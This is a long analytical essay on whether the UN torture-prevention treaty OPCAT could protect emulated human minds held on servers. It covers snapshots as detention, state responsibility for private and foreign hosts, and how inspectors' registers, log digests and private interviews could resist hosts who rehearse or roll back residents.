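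Suppose a resident asks to leave, and the firm sends a copy to another host but keeps the original running. The firm could truthfully say that it had let the person go, but both instances would remember asking to leave, and one would still be on the firm's servers. The copy's departure would not free the original, so visitors would have to consider each instance separately. There would be no problem if the person had wanted one instance to leave and the other to stay, as long as the one that stayed could still change its mind and leave.

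Keeping a snapshot could have the same result later. The firm might complete the transfer, wait a year and use the snapshot to start an instance that remembered asking to leave and found itself still there. To let someone go completely, a host would have to give up its snapshots of them as well as the running instance.

The UK Supreme Court's discussion of unconscious people offers two comparisons for a snapshot that nobody ever runs. According to Sales and Simler, "deprivation of liberty" can't sensibly be applied to a catatonic patient who can't move, express a view or ask anyone for help. But a prisoner who falls asleep or is knocked unconscious remains deprived of liberty, because someone will stop them from leaving when they wake up. In cases between these two, judges must realistically assess the person's chances of regaining consciousness. They normally presume that an unconscious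 person receiving medical treatment isn't being detained, unless the person would clearly object.

A snapshot that nobody ever runs is closer to the catatonic patient, with even less mental activity. It has no wishes that anyone could override and no experience that a longer stay could make worse. Counting every snapshot as a detainee would also give absurd totals. If the firm backed up its 10,000 residents once a day, it would add 3.65 million detainees in a year.

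If the host has paused a person against their will and only a snapshot of them remains, the sleeping prisoner is a better comparison, because they were in custody when they were paused and will be in custody if they run again. A person who chose to be paused until a certain date is more like a patient under anaesthetic, provided that the host will wake them on time and let them leave. But nobody can rule out that a snapshot will run while it still exists. It therefore makes sense to regard a backup as a means of detaining someone in the future, and a person paused in custody as still detained.

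### Whether every host is a jailer

If emulated persons always need hardware, the test may seem to cover all of them. The argument runs as follows:

1. People are deprived of liberty if they can't leave a setting without serious harm.
2. An emulated person who leaves every computer stops running, which is a serious harm.
3. Every computer that could run an emulated person has a host.
4. Therefore every emulated person is deprived of liberty, and every host is a jailer.

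Under this argument, a charity that runs emulated people at its own expense and would gladly help any of them move is as much a jailer as a firm that refuses all transfers. A definition that treats the two alike does little to help visitors find the people in most danger.

Article 4 is concerned with whether a person can leave a particular setting, so an emulated person isn't detained merely because they always need some computer to run on. Human beings can't leave the Earth's atmosphere without protection, but this doesn't make them prisoners, and a patient on a ventilator may be free to move to another hospital. A host confines an emulated person only if it keeps them on hardware it controls when they want to go elsewhere.

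A draft Northern Irish code of practice, printed with the UK judgment, says that staff caring for someone too ill to leave should ask whether the person would be allowed to go if they were able to. The equivalent question for an emulated person is whether their current host would send them to another host that was ready to receive them, which the charity would do and the firm might not.

But this hypothetical question is less reassuring for an emulated person than for a patient. Relatives can carry a patient out of a hospital that is willing to let them go. They can't remove an emulated person unless the host pauses the instance and hands over the data, so a host that ignored the request would prevent the person from leaving as effectively as one that refused it. A host that is willing today might also change its mind.

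*Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski 2022) discusses this kind of power over emulated people, or "sims". It uses the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis's definition of vulnerability, which says that one person is vulnerable to another if they need something to flourish, can get it only from the other person, and the other person is free to withhold it. Chomanski treats vulnerability as a matter of degree, so people are less vulnerable if they have several independent suppliers, if they need the thing less, or if rules limit the supplier's discretion. By this measure, an emulated person with a single unregulated host is about as vulnerable as a small child, but may remain so throughout adult life. Friends and airline passengers are vulnerable too, but usually less so and by choice, whereas nobody can ask a new emulated person for consent before they exist.

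Chomanski does not conclude that creating such a person is always wrong. In one thought experiment, a genie offers a man called Balthasar the chance to let a frozen embryo grow into a person, but with an implant that lets Balthasar change the person's personality or kill them by pressing a button. Balthasar could accept if everyone could be trusted to act justly, but would have to refuse if people were cruel. In the real world, the answer depends on whether institutions can give people like him selfish reasons to behave well. Having this power does not by itself make Balthasar an abuser, which is also a reason not to call every host a jailer, but a person under such power has good reason to want a way out of it.

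Chomanski doubts that a central authority would protect emulated people well, because its staff would be as fallible as the hosts. The article cites studies that found no effect of mandatory reporting and child-protection investigations on children's wellbeing. Chomanski has similar doubts about Anders Sandberg's proposal that emulated people should own the hardware they run on, or have legal protection for it. The article suggests letting emulated people pay competing protection agencies, or choose their citizenship, so that they can leave a protector that fails them. Each agency would have a commercial reason to look for badly treated emulated people, who would be potential customers. If emulation preserves personal identity, people could sign up with an agency before being scanned.

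Competition of this kind would help only people who could already reach the market. A host that kept a resident offline could prevent them from finding or paying an agency, and an agency that ran the resident on its own machines would be a new host. Chomanski also assumes that sims could earn an income, which leaves out residents who can't afford to move. The proposal therefore works better alongside a guaranteed right of transfer than in place of one.

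An emulated person with the right to leave would still need hardware, but they would have more possible suppliers, and the host would have less discretion. For this right to work, someone would have to guarantee a place elsewhere for people who couldn't pay, and the old host would have to surrender its snapshots. Deadlines would have to be set in subjective time, since a week's notice would be about 19 years for one of the firm's residents. A person who trusted the host to complete the transfer could instead ask to be paused until it was done.

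If the charity offered all this, its residents would be free to leave, and the charity would not be detaining them. But if no other host existed, they would have nowhere to go, and under the Subcommittee's reasoning about missing support, its building would still be a place of deprivation of liberty. That classification would not imply that the charity had done anything wrong, since inspectors visit well-run nursing homes on the same basis.

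A host also could not keep visitors out merely by promising its residents a right of transfer. Article 4 covers places where people "may be" deprived of their liberty, so visitors could still go in to find out whether anyone who asked to leave had managed to.

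## Private hosts, home computers and servers abroad

The Optional Protocol binds governments, so visitors have no right to inspect a firm's servers, even if nobody can leave them, unless the state has some part in keeping people there. If a kidnapper locks someone in a cellar, the police deal with it rather than a visiting body. Since companies and private individuals own most computers, this requirement could exclude more emulated persons from inspections than any doubt about whether a server is a "place".

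### Orders and acquiescence

Paragraph 1 of Article 4 covers deprivation of liberty that a public authority orders, instigates, consents to or acquiesces in, but paragraph 2 mentions only people who may not leave "by order of any judicial, administrative or other authority". No judge or official has ordered the firm's 10,000 residents to stay, so if paragraph 2 sets the limit, the government could know about them, do nothing, and still turn the visitors away.

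A similar problem arose in Kazakhstan, where ministries disagreed over whether the treaty covered care homes and children's homes, according to *‘Deprivation of liberty’ as per Article 4 of OPCAT*, a 2011 analysis by the University of Bristol's Human Rights Implementation Centre. The Russian text uses a phrase that literally means holding someone under armed guard, and care homes don't have armed guards. The Kyrgyz Republic, apparently facing the same difficulty, drafted a law that let its inspectors into both "places of deprivation of liberty" and "places of restriction of liberty".

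The Centre concluded that the broader wording of paragraph 1 should prevail, based on the drafting history and on what visitors were already doing. In 2009 the Estonian and Polish national mechanisms visited psychiatric hospitals and social care homes, and no member state had objected to the kinds of places that the UN Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture chose. If only orders counted, the words about instigation, consent and acquiescence would have no effect. The grammar also allows the broader reading, since "by order" may qualify only the last item in paragraph 2, placement in a custodial setting, and not "detention or imprisonment".

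The argument from practice is weaker for a private server than for a care home. Courts and social services often place people in care homes and pay for their stay, so a government that allows visits there has not necessarily accepted visits to a business that found its residents without official help.

The UN Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture reads the two paragraphs together. Paragraph 2 shows that the setting may be public or private, and paragraph 1 lists the ways the state may be involved. The Subcommittee's test is whether the state "exercises or might be expected to exercise a regulatory function" over the situation.

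The word "expected" is ambiguous. If it means "predicted", inspectors could not visit hosts in a country that has never regulated emulation, because nobody could predict that its government would start. If it means that a government ought to regulate the place, anywhere a kidnapper holds a victim would also qualify, because every state ought to prevent kidnapping. The Subcommittee's examples suggest a meaning in between, since most are institutions that house people who depend on them. A commercial host is similar enough to a private nursing home that a government would struggle to justify regulating only the nursing home.

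### From a prison server to an unlicensed host

If a court sentenced an emulated person to five years on a server belonging to the prison service, that would be detention by order and would satisfy both paragraphs. The same would be true if the prison service rented the server from a cloud company. According to the Subcommittee, a state remains responsible for how its contractors treat detainees and must let visitors into the facilities they run.

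If the firm has a government licence to run emulated persons, the licence shows that the state regulates it, and visitors may enter any place where people "may be" deprived of their liberty. The Subcommittee defines consent as express agreement to the deprivation of liberty, so the firm's lawyers might argue that the government agreed only to hosting, since the licence obliges the firm to let residents go. That argument might succeed if consent were the only test. Planning permission or a grid connection would be much weaker evidence of regulation, because every office block has those.

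An unlicensed host may still be open to visits if the state acquiesces, which the Subcommittee takes to mean that the authorities "are or should have been aware" of the confinement and take no action. The Subcommittee has visited daaras, traditional Qur'anic schools, because it thinks young children may be deprived of their liberty there with the state's tacit consent. It also counts clandestine clinics that claim to "treat" homosexuality among such places.

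It is hard to decide what officials should have noticed. A hall large enough for 10,000 emulated persons would probably use a conspicuous amount of electricity, and a former employee might complain. If a ministry received a credible complaint and ignored it, there would be a strong case that the state had acquiesced. But if the state had banned such hosts and was seriously looking for them, it would be hard to argue that it had acquiesced in one it had not found, so the visitors' legal claim would be weakest against the best-hidden hosts.

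### Someone's computer at home

A man who obtained a stolen snapshot of an emulated person could run it on a computer in his spare room and torment that person for years of subjective time without the neighbours hearing anything.

Article 4 does not exempt private homes. National mechanisms have visited people in home confinement, and the Subcommittee recognises that people with disabilities can be deprived of their liberty in family homes if they have no support to live elsewhere. But in those cases the state has ordered the confinement or failed to provide a service. A man with a stolen snapshot is more like a kidnapper. If the law forbids what he is doing and the police enforce it, the state has not acquiesced in the detention. If there is no such law, or the police ignore reports because the victim is "only software", the state probably has acquiesced.

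Bostrom and Shulman would extend public control much further. They argue that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware capable of housing digital minds, "including by monitoring privately owned computers", because someone could create, imprison, mistreat or murder such minds invisibly inside a single machine. They suggest something like the services that protect children from abuse at home.

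The obvious objection to inspecting private computers is that it would threaten everyone's privacy. The Subcommittee lets the visiting bodies decide which places might be holding people deprived of their liberty. If any sufficiently powerful computer might hold someone, visitors could search all such computers without a warrant or any suspicion. Unlike a prison visit, which mostly exposes the prison itself, a search of a home computer exposes medical records, photographs and years of private messages, many of them written by people other than the owner. The visitors would also need to get past any encryption. A law that forced everyone to leave a back door for them would also help thieves, including those who steal snapshots of emulated persons. The governments most inclined to torture would especially want a standing power to search dissidents' computers. Even if nobody used the power, a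 journalist who knew about it might stop keeping notes on her sources.

The treaty offers a computer's owner little protection. Under Article 14(2) of the Optional Protocol, a government may object to a Subcommittee visit only for pressing reasons of defence, public safety, natural disaster or serious disorder at the place itself, and only while these temporarily prevent the visit. Privacy is not among the permitted grounds, and Article 20, which covers national mechanisms, lists no grounds for objection. Leaving out privacy makes sense for prisons and hospitals. But RFE/RL (2002) reported that even when the subject was prisons, the United States complained during the negotiations that the draft conflicted with its constitution, "particularly with respect to matters of search and seizure". That complaint would be far stronger if the visitors wanted to search people's homes.

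Bostrom and Shulman answer the privacy objection by suggesting a digital inspector that would have full access to the machine, report whether anyone was committing a crime, and then discard its memories of the inspection. Its source code could be public so that anyone could check how it worked. This design would largely address the fear that inspectors would gossip or keep copies, but it would not stop a government from widening the definition of a crime and using the same inspector to look for banned books. Bostrom and Shulman also concede that wider use of cryptography might make some things easier to hide, in which case the inspections could fall mainly on people who were hiding nothing.

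The treaty's own safeguard is confidentiality. The UN Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture advised national mechanisms, in its ninth annual report, that they may not disclose personal data without the person's express consent, even where national law obliges them to report crimes. A visitor who found evidence of tax fraud on a home computer could not give the police the owner's name. But the rule would also protect the man with the stolen snapshot. The visitors could report that people were torturing emulated persons at home, but not anything that would identify him. A general report can still lead to new rules and better supervision in a prison with a hundred guards, but it would not get a victim out of a spare room. The police would have to seize the machine.

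#### Scale, suspicion and licences

One way to keep inspectors out of homes would be to exempt machines with less than a petabyte of fast memory, which would cover practically every home today. An emulated person needs one to three petabytes of memory, as much as 31,000 to 94,000 home computers with 32 gigabytes each. Hard disks are cheaper, and 50 to 150 disks of 20 terabytes could store a snapshot, but reading each disk at 250 megabytes a second takes about 22 hours. If the software had to go through all its data for every simulated millisecond, one second of subjective time would take two and a half years.

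The threshold would become less useful as memory got cheaper or emulations got smaller. Counting residents instead would be worse, because it would exempt someone who holds a single victim. A fixed legal threshold would also resemble Australia's division between primary and secondary places of detention, to which the Committee against Torture objected. In its ninth annual report, the Subcommittee takes a more flexible approach, telling national mechanisms to bear proportionality in mind when they set their priorities. They could visit the largest hosts first without giving up the right to visit smaller ones.

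Another option would be to require evidence and a judge's permission before anyone searched a computer. Many legal systems already require this for searches of homes, but in data centers it would defeat the purpose of preventive visits, which are meant to take place before anyone has evidence. The drawback for homes is that a person sealed inside a computer can't call for help, and a careful owner may leave few clues beyond an unusual electricity bill or a payment for a stolen snapshot.

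Licensing seems the best of the three, provided that the police can still search unlicensed premises with a warrant. Anyone who wanted to run an emulated person would need a licence and would have to accept unannounced visits, much as childminders may have to accept inspections of their homes. Everyone else's computer would remain private. The licence would also show that the state regulated the host, which would settle most arguments about Article 4.

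Sadists would not apply for licences, but the authorities could make it harder for them to obtain a victim, since every emulated person starts with a brain scan that only a well-equipped laboratory could make. Bostrom and Shulman compare pirating a digital mind to kidnapping and human trafficking. If laboratories and licensed hosts had to account for every snapshot, the police could start from a missing one instead of searching houses at random. Chip registries and remote monitoring might narrow the search further. Some victims would still go undiscovered, as some kidnapped people do now. That is a serious failing, but letting the state search every powerful computer without suspicion would be dangerous even under a fairly decent government.

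### Leased prisons and military bases

A licence is of limited use if the host can put its servers in another country. The Subcommittee follows the French text's "jurisdiction or control" rather than the English text's "jurisdiction and control", because it thinks requiring both would create "grey areas" incompatible with an absolute ban on torture. The choice matters most when a state has only one of the two. In November 2000, for example, the CPT visited Transnistria, which legally belongs to Moldova but is outside its control.

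States have also detained people on foreign soil by agreement. From 2010 Belgium rented a prison in the Dutch town of Tilburg for its own prisoners, and the CPT visited it in 2011 and reported to both governments. For arrangements like this, the Subcommittee's ninth annual report advises that national mechanisms from both countries should be able to visit the facility and make recommendations to both governments, and that the higher standard should apply if the two countries' standards differ. But Belgium has signed the Optional Protocol without ratifying it, according to the Dutch government's treaty database, while the Netherlands ratified it in 2010. The treaty therefore gave the Dutch mechanism, but no one from Belgium, a right to visit Tilburg. Belgium's prisoners gained this protection when they were moved to the Netherlands, and prisoners moved from the Netherlands to Belgium would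 have lost it.

The Convention against Torture can apply to a site abroad that a state controls but does not lease. The United Kingdom once argued that parts of the Convention did not apply to its forces in Afghanistan and Iraq, because those countries were not under its jurisdiction. The Committee against Torture rejected this and held that the Convention extends to all areas under a state's effective control. The Association for the Prevention of Torture's *Application of OPCAT to a State Party’s places of military detention* (2009) concludes from this and similar rulings that a national mechanism may visit its own country's military detention sites abroad.

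The Subcommittee adds that a state can't in good faith escape visits by deliberately outsourcing detention to another country or to an "international zone". Even where a state lacks effective control over a place, it must do everything in its power to help visitors get in, for example by negotiating an agreement. A government that rented foreign servers for its emulated prisoners to avoid inspection would clearly be in breach. It is less clear how these rules apply when a private firm moves its servers abroad for cheap electricity.

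### A Dutch company with servers in Malaysia

Suppose a Dutch company keeps 10,000 emulated persons in a data center in Malaysia, and the employees who start, pause and delete them work in an office in Chile. The Netherlands and Chile have joined the Optional Protocol, but Malaysia has not.

The place of deprivation of liberty is the data center in Malaysia, because the hardware is there. Malaysia has jurisdiction over the building, but the treaty does not oblige it to admit anyone. A Dutch inspector would therefore have no right to enter.

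The Dutch government has jurisdiction over the company and could fine it, withdraw its licence or order its directors to let the visitors in. But the treaty alone probably doesn't give the Dutch visitors a right to enter, because Article 4 requires the *place* to be under the state's jurisdiction or control. The Committee against Torture does count indirect control over persons in detention, and one could argue that the government has such control over the residents through the company. In the military cases, however, the state's own forces held the prisoners. If a company's nationality were enough, Dutch visitors could claim a right to enter every workers' dormitory that a Dutch company owned abroad, and it is hard to believe that the member states agreed to this.

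Dutch law could also deny the company a license unless its contract with the Malaysian landlord gave visitors a right of entry. The Subcommittee recommends a similar arrangement for leased prisons. Visitors could then enter as the company's guests, unless the Malaysian government stopped them.

The people at the controls are in an office in Chile, but nobody is detained there. The Chilean mechanism might argue that Article 20 allows it to enter the office as one of the "installations and facilities" of a place of detention. A prison's control room would surely count even if it were across the street. The argument fails, however, if the data center is not under Chile's jurisdiction or control. The Chilean parliament could close this gap with a law that covered remote control rooms. Visits under that law could be quite informative, since the staff could see and alter almost everything that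 happened to the residents, but visitors would have to trust what appeared on the screens.

The answer would be different if Dutch courts had sentenced the 10,000 people. The Netherlands would then be detaining them by order, through a contractor, and would have to secure access for visitors. If Malaysia refused, the obvious remedy would be to bring the prisoners home. Sending one snapshot over a connection of 100 gigabits a second would take 22 to 67 hours, so sending all 10,000 over a single connection would take 25 to 76 years. To move them quickly, the government would need thousands of connections or a shipment of disks. A host trying to move emulated people abroad to avoid a visit would face the same difficulty, unless it already kept copies there.

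### Where the treaty applies

The Optional Protocol had 96 member states by November 2025, after Bangladesh and Colombia joined, according to Scoop's *UN Torture Prevention Body Announces 2026 Visit Plan As Liquidity Challenges Persist* (2025). The United States and China, which have more large data centers than any other countries, have neither signed nor joined it. The Dutch treaty database also shows no ratification by Japan, India, South Korea, Canada, Singapore, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates. Most of Europe has joined, including the United Kingdom, Germany, France and the Nordic countries. Ireland, which has one of Europe's largest concentrations of data centers, signed in 2007 but has not ratified. If emulated persons lived where the large data centers are today, the treaty would not cover most of them.

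The treaty also does not cover every territory of its member states. New Zealand's ratification excludes Tokelau, and the database lists the Isle of Man as the only territory to which the United Kingdom has extended the treaty. A host might therefore avoid inspection under the treaty by placing its servers in a member state's territory that is not covered.

The United States and China have both ratified the Convention, so they could join the protocol at any time, but their record on it is discouraging. In July 2002 the United States asked the UN's Economic and Social Council to reopen the draft for further negotiation. According to Amnesty International UK, China, Cuba, Egypt, Libya and Sudan supported the request. The Council refused and adopted the draft by 35 votes to 8, with the United States abstaining. The American delegate had called the visits overly intrusive for a federal country,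 because international inspectors could enter state prisons without the state governments' approval.

By November the American government was also arguing that the inspections would be too weak. The US State Department's *EUR Daily Press Guidance* (2002) doubted that scheduled visits in rotation would reduce torture as well as targeted ones, and objected that countries outside the treaty would have to help pay for the inspections. More targeted visits would be more intrusive, so it is difficult to satisfy both the complaint that inspections are too weak and the complaint that they are too intrusive. Inspecting a data center full of commercial secrets would give the government further reasons to object.

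Membership does not guarantee inspections either. UN Geneva (2026) reports the Subcommittee's concern that many member states are making no effort to set up a national mechanism. The treaty gives states one year to do so, but Benin, which ratified it in 2006, is listed among the countries with new mechanisms in 2025. The Subcommittee can't easily make up for the missing national inspections. It made only four visits in 2025, half the number it had planned, because the UN was short of cash.

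Member states could also protect residents by regulating exports. European data protection law already restricts sending personal data to countries with weaker safeguards, and a similar rule could forbid hosts to move residents to servers abroad that inspectors could not visit. But some residents might want to move to the United States, perhaps because a host there was cheaper or their friends already lived on its servers, and a ban on all such moves would mean the state was preventing them from leaving. The rule should therefore apply only to transfers that the host initiates, and someone independent of the host should ask each departing resident in private whether the move was their own idea.

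## The visitors' powers and their equivalents in a data center

Article 14 of the Optional Protocol lets the Subcommittee find out how many people the firm holds, where they are and how it treats them. Its members may go anywhere on the premises and talk in private to anyone they choose. Article 20 gives national preventive mechanisms the same powers, except that only Article 14 describes access as "unrestricted". *Optional Protocol to the UN Convention against Torture* (2010), an implementation manual by the Association for the Prevention of Torture and the Inter-American Institute of Human Rights, concludes that the treaty's purpose requires both bodies to be equally free to work.

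The Optional Protocol gives visitors powers designed for prisoners who each have one body, live at the same speed as their visitors, and cannot be restored to an earlier state. Each power therefore needs some adaptation to serve the same purpose on a server.

### A register of instances

In a prison, visitors can check the register of detainees against the number of beds and guards. The Human Rights Committee, which supervises the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, wants such registers to include each detainee's name and location and the names of the officials responsible, and says relatives and friends should be able to consult them (General Comment 20, reprinted in the UN Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture and Committee for the Prevention of Torture in Africa's *Compilation of Documents on Torture Prevention*).

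A host's register would have to list instances, because a host can mistreat one instance of a person and leave another alone. Each entry would give the person's name, the snapshot or instance they came from, the machines they run on and their speed. It would also show when the host started, paused or deleted the instance, and which employee gave the order. A second list would show where each snapshot is, when the host made it and who can start it.

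Together the two lists form a family tree. Every instance should descend from a listed snapshot or from another instance, and every branch should end with someone who is recorded as running, paused, transferred or deleted. If the record doesn't show what happened to an instance, visitors should react as they would if a prison had signed a prisoner in and never signed them out. Deleted instances would stay on the register, as prisoners who die in custody do.

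The firm's register has to record each event as it happens. A prison can count its inmates once a night, but a nightly count of instances would be nearly useless. If the firm started an instance at 12:05 and deleted it at 12:15, that person would have lived through almost a week of subjective time without appearing in any count.

### Logs of what the host did

Visitors are also entitled to information about treatment and conditions. In *Obligations of States parties to the Optional Protocol* (2014), the UN Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture insists that this includes every document it requests, whether before or during a visit. The table lists the kinds of records that visitors use in prisons and their nearest equivalents on a server.

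| Prison record | Equivalent on a server |
|---|---|
| Disciplinary register | Pauses, changes of speed and periods of isolation, with reasons |
| Medical file | Edits to a person's mind or memory, with evidence of consent |
| Timetable of cell, work and exercise | Subjective hours spent working, resting, alone and in company |
| Food and sanitation | Settings for the surroundings and for sensations such as hunger and pain |
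| Interrogation record | Every interview by staff, including interviews with copies, and who was present |
| Transfers | Copies, moves between machines and restorations from a snapshot |

Edits need the closest attention, because a person may approve of an edit only because the edit made them do so. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that earlier saved states of a digital mind could observe the effects of later changes and then approve or veto them. This independent judgment would be much more reliable than the edited person's signed consent. Obtaining it would also mean starting another instance, who would need somewhere to live afterwards.

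The firm hosting the emulated persons writes the logs, just as a prison governor writes the prison's registers. But visitors to a prison can check the registers against a bruise or a cellmate's memory. The firm could delete a log entry and restore the victim from a snapshot taken before the abuse, leaving no discrepancy to find. Atlas of Torture, an online resource on torture prevention, suggests asking whether cameras in police stations record all the time and who may see the recordings. Visitors to a server should ask the same questions about its logs, and also ask who can erase them.

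One technical safeguard is a *digest*, a short string of characters that software calculates from a file and that changes if anyone alters the file. If the firm had to send the visiting body a digest of its whole log every minute, the visitors could tell if it later rewrote earlier entries. A digest would not reveal events that the firm had never logged. Visitors would also have to rely on search software and samples, because a single day's entries would cover about 27,000 years of people's lives.

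### Machines, software and simulated rooms

Visitors to a prison may enter the isolation cells, kitchens, workshops and staff quarters, and the staff may not direct where they go. The manual explains that unless visitors are free to open any door, they can't be sure they have had access to all the detainees.

Visitors would learn much less from opening every door in a server hall than from doing so in a prison. They might notice a cabinet missing from the floor plan, or a cable running to a building nobody had mentioned, but they could not tell by looking at a rack whether anyone was running on it. They need access to the management software the firm uses to start, pause, copy and delete people. This software serves the same function as a prison's keys and corridors, so the treaty's phrase "installations and facilities" ought to include it. The visitors' account should be read-only, since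 a wrong command could delete someone.

The visitors would also want to see the simulated surroundings. At 1,000 times human speed, a twenty-minute tour would last two weeks for the residents, who would see the visitors as almost motionless. The firm could slow the simulation down for the tour, or the visitors could watch a recording. In either case, the firm's software would generate the images, and it could show the visitors a library while the residents saw a cell. The visitors would have to check the images against the signals the software sends to the residents' senses and against what the residents told them.

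The Human Rights Committee also asks states to keep places of detention free of equipment that could be used for torture. A guard's electric baton can simply be removed, but the software that lets an emulated person feel a hand on their shoulder might also be able to cause them agony, and removing it would take away their sense of touch. Visitors could instead recommend a limit on how much pain the software can produce and ask who has permission to raise that limit.

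### An interview without witnesses

The private interview is probably the most important power, since detainees know things that no record contains. Visitors may hold it "without witnesses", which means at least out of the staff's hearing and perhaps out of their sight. The Nelson Mandela Rules, the UN's minimum standards for prisons, call for interviews that are "private and fully confidential". Visitors may reject the room that the authorities offer, which could be bugged. *Spying on Attorneys at GTMO* describes how lawyers at Guantánamo Bay found microphones inside imitation smoke detectors, in rooms that the authorities had assigned for private talks with clients.

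A visitor who distrusts a room in a prison can ask to talk in the yard. An emulated person has no equivalent, because every simulated place is on the host's machines. The host could record the words, or take a snapshot of the person just before the interview and save everything the visitors said. If the software always gives the same result from the same starting point and inputs, the host could run the interview again and stop it anywhere to ask its own questions. Bostrom and Shulman hold that running the same program twice produces twice as much experience, so each replay, unlike a recording, would put another person through the interview.

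The Association for the Prevention of Torture cites the view that electronic recording of police interviews protects suspects from abuse and officers from false accusations. But those suspects want outsiders to know what happened in the room, while the resident here wants to keep it from the host.

#### Hardware that the visitors control

The visitors could avoid direct eavesdropping by running the person on their own machines. The host would pause the person, send over the snapshot and keep no instance running. The visitors would start the person on hardware with no connection to the host's network, hold the interview, then pause the person again and send back a new snapshot. They would also need the host's emulation software, and their engineers would have to search it for hidden recording functions.

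The visitors could not carry such a machine with them. Running one person at human speed takes far less computing power than running them at the firm's usual speed, but it takes just as much memory. That is one to three petabytes, or 500 to 1,500 servers with two terabytes each. A permanent interview suite in the firm's building seems more realistic. It would be built as a condition of the firm's licence, and the visiting body would control access to it. Over an internal connection of ten terabits a second, moving a person into the suite would take 13 to 40 minutes, and moving them back would take the same time. They would be paused during each move and would notice nothing.

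The cheaper alternative is to use the host's machines and ask for an *attestation*, a cryptographically signed record of which software a chip is running. If the visitors' own software ran in a part of the chip that the host could not read, the host might not be able to listen. But the visitors would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the chip would have to withstand tampering by a host that owned the building and could work on the chip for as long as it liked.

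#### After the interview

Even an interview on the visitors' own hardware stays private only until the person returns to the host's servers with a memory of it. The host could then start a copy, question it until it talked, and delete it. A prisoner whom guards interrogate after a visit may be able to tell the next visitors, but the original instance would not know that its copy had been questioned.

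If the person agrees, the visitors could keep the memory of the interview from the host by sending back the version from before it. This would be drastic, because whoever gave the interview would stop existing or lose an hour of their life. It also would not guarantee secrecy, because the host could start a copy from the same snapshot, send in an employee posing as a visitor, and probably hear much the same answers. The host could do this with any snapshot of the person, so the only complete protection is for the person to move to another host and for the old one to surrender its snapshots.

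This trick would also undermine real visits. A resident who had suffered for confiding in a false visitor could not tell whether the next one was real, since the host controls everything that residents see and could forge any badge or password. A prison governor who tried this would need actors, and the prisoners would soon warn each other. Residents who say nothing to visitors may therefore be silent only because they doubt the visitors are real.

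### Slowing someone down to talk

A visitor who speaks at an ordinary pace takes about four seconds to ask a ten-word question. A resident running at 1,000 times human speed would wait more than an hour for the end of the sentence, and an hour's interview would last about 42 days for the resident. To make conversation possible, the host or the visitors would have to slow the resident down.

A slowed interview would last only an hour for the resident, while everyone they knew on the firm's servers would live through six weeks. The resident might miss a birthday, a deadline or a friend's last days before a transfer. That is a lot to ask of someone who is doing the visitors a favour, so the visitors should not slow a resident without consent. The *Guidelines of the Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture* (2015) require the UN subcommittee's delegations to respect an interviewee's privacy and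 autonomy.

Consent from someone in custody is always a little doubtful. The Covenant on Civil and Political Rights bans medical and scientific experiments without free consent, and the Human Rights Committee wants special protection for detainees because they may not be able to give it. Slowing a person down for a conversation is not an experiment, but the same doubt applies if the request comes from the host, which controls their living conditions, so the visitors should make the request themselves. The UN Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture advised one national mechanism to prepare a leaflet explaining informed consent. Visitors could send something similar to all 10,000 residents at once, so that the host would not learn whom they wanted to interview. This would hardly delay the visit, because residents could take a full day of subjective time to decide and still answer in under a minute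 and a half of real time.

Residents who refused could still answer questions in writing at their normal speed. They could spend a week on a careful reply while ten minutes passed for the visitors, but the host could read every word.

Another solution is to slow the whole building to human speed during the interviews. Residents would not fall behind their friends in the building, though they would all lose time relative to people on other servers. The firm would lose almost all of its production for those hours and would complain. But anyone the firm was mistreating elsewhere in the building would suffer for one hour during an hour-long interview, instead of six weeks.

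### Rehearsed witnesses

Prison governors have always been able to coach inmates and put forward the most contented ones, so Article 14 lets visitors choose whom to interview, and, according to the manual, delegations also pick a representative number of detainees at random. In a data center, random selection is little use if the host can then choose which version of the selected person the visitors interview.

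Suppose the visitors ask to see a particular resident, and the staff say they need ten minutes to locate her. The firm pauses 100 other residents to free their machines and runs 100 copies of her, each of which lives for almost a week in those ten minutes. Some copies sleep well, some get a kind letter from a friend, and some hear a threat. Staff posing as visitors interview them all. The firm then deletes them, prepares a fresh copy in whichever way produced the fewest complaints, and presents her to the real visitors. She has no memory of the rehearsals and may believe everything she says.

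The firm would have a good chance of getting a copy that kept quiet, even if the witness were determined to speak. If she would mention the abuse in 95% of interviews, about five of the 100 copies would keep quiet, and the probability that at least one did would be 1 − 0.95^100, or more than 99%. A copy that kept quiet by chance might speak up the next time, but the firm could compare the quiet copies with the rest to learn what had made the difference. Bostrom and Shulman warn that exact copies would make it possible to experiment on a mind to find its psychological weaknesses, and a rehearsal is such an experiment. The rehearsal would also be a serious wrong in itself, because the firm would use 100 people as test subjects for a week without their consent and then delete them.

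Asking unexpected questions would help a little, but it would help more to make the firm commit to each resident's state before it knew whom the visitors wanted to see. If the firm had to send the visiting body a digest of every resident's snapshot each night, the visitors could name a person and a date, and the firm would have to produce a snapshot that matched the digest. A copy it had prepared that morning would not match. The firm could still rehearse residents before it calculated the digests, but it would have to rehearse all of them. With room for 100 extra copies, one round of rehearsals would take ten minutes for one resident and more than two months for all 10,000.

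A person woken by this method would know nothing of what had happened since the snapshot. If the original was still running, the visitors would have created a second instance and would be responsible for it. Digests also offer no protection if the firm has permanently edited its residents to be content.

### Deletion and rollback as reprisals

Articles 15 and 21 forbid any authority or official to order, apply, permit or tolerate a sanction against someone for giving information to the visitors, "whether true or false". The person must not be "otherwise prejudiced in any way". The manual counts beatings, the loss of privileges, transfers and lawsuits as sanctions. The protection has to cover false statements because the authorities could otherwise punish anyone by calling them a liar. Editing emulated people because of what they told the visitors would also be a sanction, even if their story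 of abuse was wrong and the host blamed it on a software fault and offered to "repair" the memory.

Deletion is the most obvious reprisal, and the register should show it. Rollback is harder to detect. The host restores the person from a snapshot made before the interview, and they carry on, apparently unharmed, with no memory of speaking to anyone. The host could also leave the original alone and torment a copy that remembers the interview. In that sense the copy also gave the information, and the treaty should protect it too.

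The *Policy of the Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture* (2016) starts from the imperative to "do no harm". If the UN Subcommittee fears reprisals, it can raise the matter with the officials in charge, return to the place, ask the national mechanism to follow up, or suspend the whole visit. A return visit works in a prison because the prisoner can say what has happened since the last one. A rollback could erase a resident's memory of a reprisal, and the resident would then sincerely report that nothing had happened. The visitors could ask each interviewee to remember a code word and check it when they came back. If the resident had forgotten it, that would be a reason to examine the logs, but a host that could read the word in the person's memory might be able to put it back after the rollback.

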